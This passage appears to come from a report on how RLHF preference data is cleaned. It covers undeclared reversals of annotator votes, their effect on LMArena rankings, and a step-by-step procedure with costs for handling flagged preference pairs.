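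None of these reasons makes the votes mistakes, although Movva and colleagues call many of the votes "misaligned" and present reversing them as data curation. A developer who records the reversal as noise removal wrongly suggests to readers that the voters made errors, and hides the safety policy behind the change from anyone who might dispute it.

The policy can have large effects outside training. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ranking of language models with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

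Developers can also misjudge which preference they are overriding. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. Hostility to environmental concerns seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A developer who reversed those labels to make a model favour sustainability would have rewarded irrelevant answers.

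A declared override would state the rule, the reason, the number of labels changed and who made the decision. The developer could also leave the votes as they are and add new pairs labelled under the safety policy. That costs more but avoids attributing choices to people who did not make them. Movva and colleagues did not test this option.

### A procedure for flagged pairs

The evidence supports a sequence of steps, although nobody appears to have tested them together. In the nearest test, Yeh and colleagues used source-aware cleaning, which matched the treatment to the likely cause, and it did no better than treating all the flagged pairs the same way. The costs in the table assume 10,000 flagged pairs in a dataset of 100,000.

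| Step | Main cost | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Save the raw data | Storage, and protecting annotators' privacy | None needed for performance |
| Recheck a random sample | 900 judgements for 300 pairs with three judges each | Min and colleagues rechecked 100 suspicious pairs |
| Flip confirmed mislabels | Up to 30,000 judgements to confirm every pair | Flipping after a unanimous vote by reward models, with clear gains only on Anthropic-HH |
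| Delete no-answer pairs | Less data on some topics | No separate test of these pairs |
| Keep contested pairs with annotator information | Repeated questions and a more complex model | Mostly simulated groups |
| Use soft labels where the cause is unknown | Little beyond the recheck | No test with values taken from a recheck |
| Report changes by group | Demographic data and analysis | No published rates for preference pairs |
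| Compare models with and without cleaning | Nine training runs for three datasets with three runs each | PrefCleanBench, apparently with one run per result |

Rechecking a sample shows how common mislabels are, but not which of the other 9,700 pairs are mislabelled. A developer who can't recheck them all can start with the pairs most likely to be mislabelled, such as those where every reward model in a committee scores the rejected response higher. If a random sample from that group contains far more mislabels than correct labels, flipping the rest unchecked is a reasonable risk, and the developer should record which labels were flipped this way.

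The recheck should let judges accept or reject each answer separately, as Chua and colleagues did, so that judges who accept both don't appear to disagree. Separate ratings also identify pairs in which both answers are bad, but each pair then needs two judgements instead of one, and more if judges give reasons.

For contested pairs, the developer should keep each person's label, anonymous ID and any repeated answers, even if the first reward model can't use them. The developer can then use those records to train a group-specific model later, but must still decide how much weight to give each group and should declare that decision too.

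Soft labels suit the flagged pairs that remain after these steps. Suppose a sample of them contains 30% mislabels, 50% correct labels and 20% with no clear answer. Counting half of the unclear ones as wrong gives q = 0.4, and training then stops at a gap of 0.41 in favour of the recorded choice. Using this q for every remaining pair would also weaken any sincere minority preference that the recheck missed, so the developer should estimate q separately for each topic where the sample is large enough.

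The report on groups should count flips and reduced weights as well as deletions, since a flip doesn't change how many pairs a group has. It should also break the counts down by topic and by which kind of answer lost, because many minorities are not defined by demographics. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls for audits of this kind before deployment, arguing that averaging can disadvantage a group through the design of the training objective, though its evidence comes from controlled data.

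For the final comparison, the developer needs a model trained on the raw data, one trained on the cleaned data, and one trained after deleting as many pairs at random as the cleaning removed. The third model shows how much of any gain comes just from having fewer pairs. The developer should test all three on the same uncleaned held-out labels and report results for each group. Where the models disagree, people from the affected groups should read the answers, because the held-out labels also contain mistakes.
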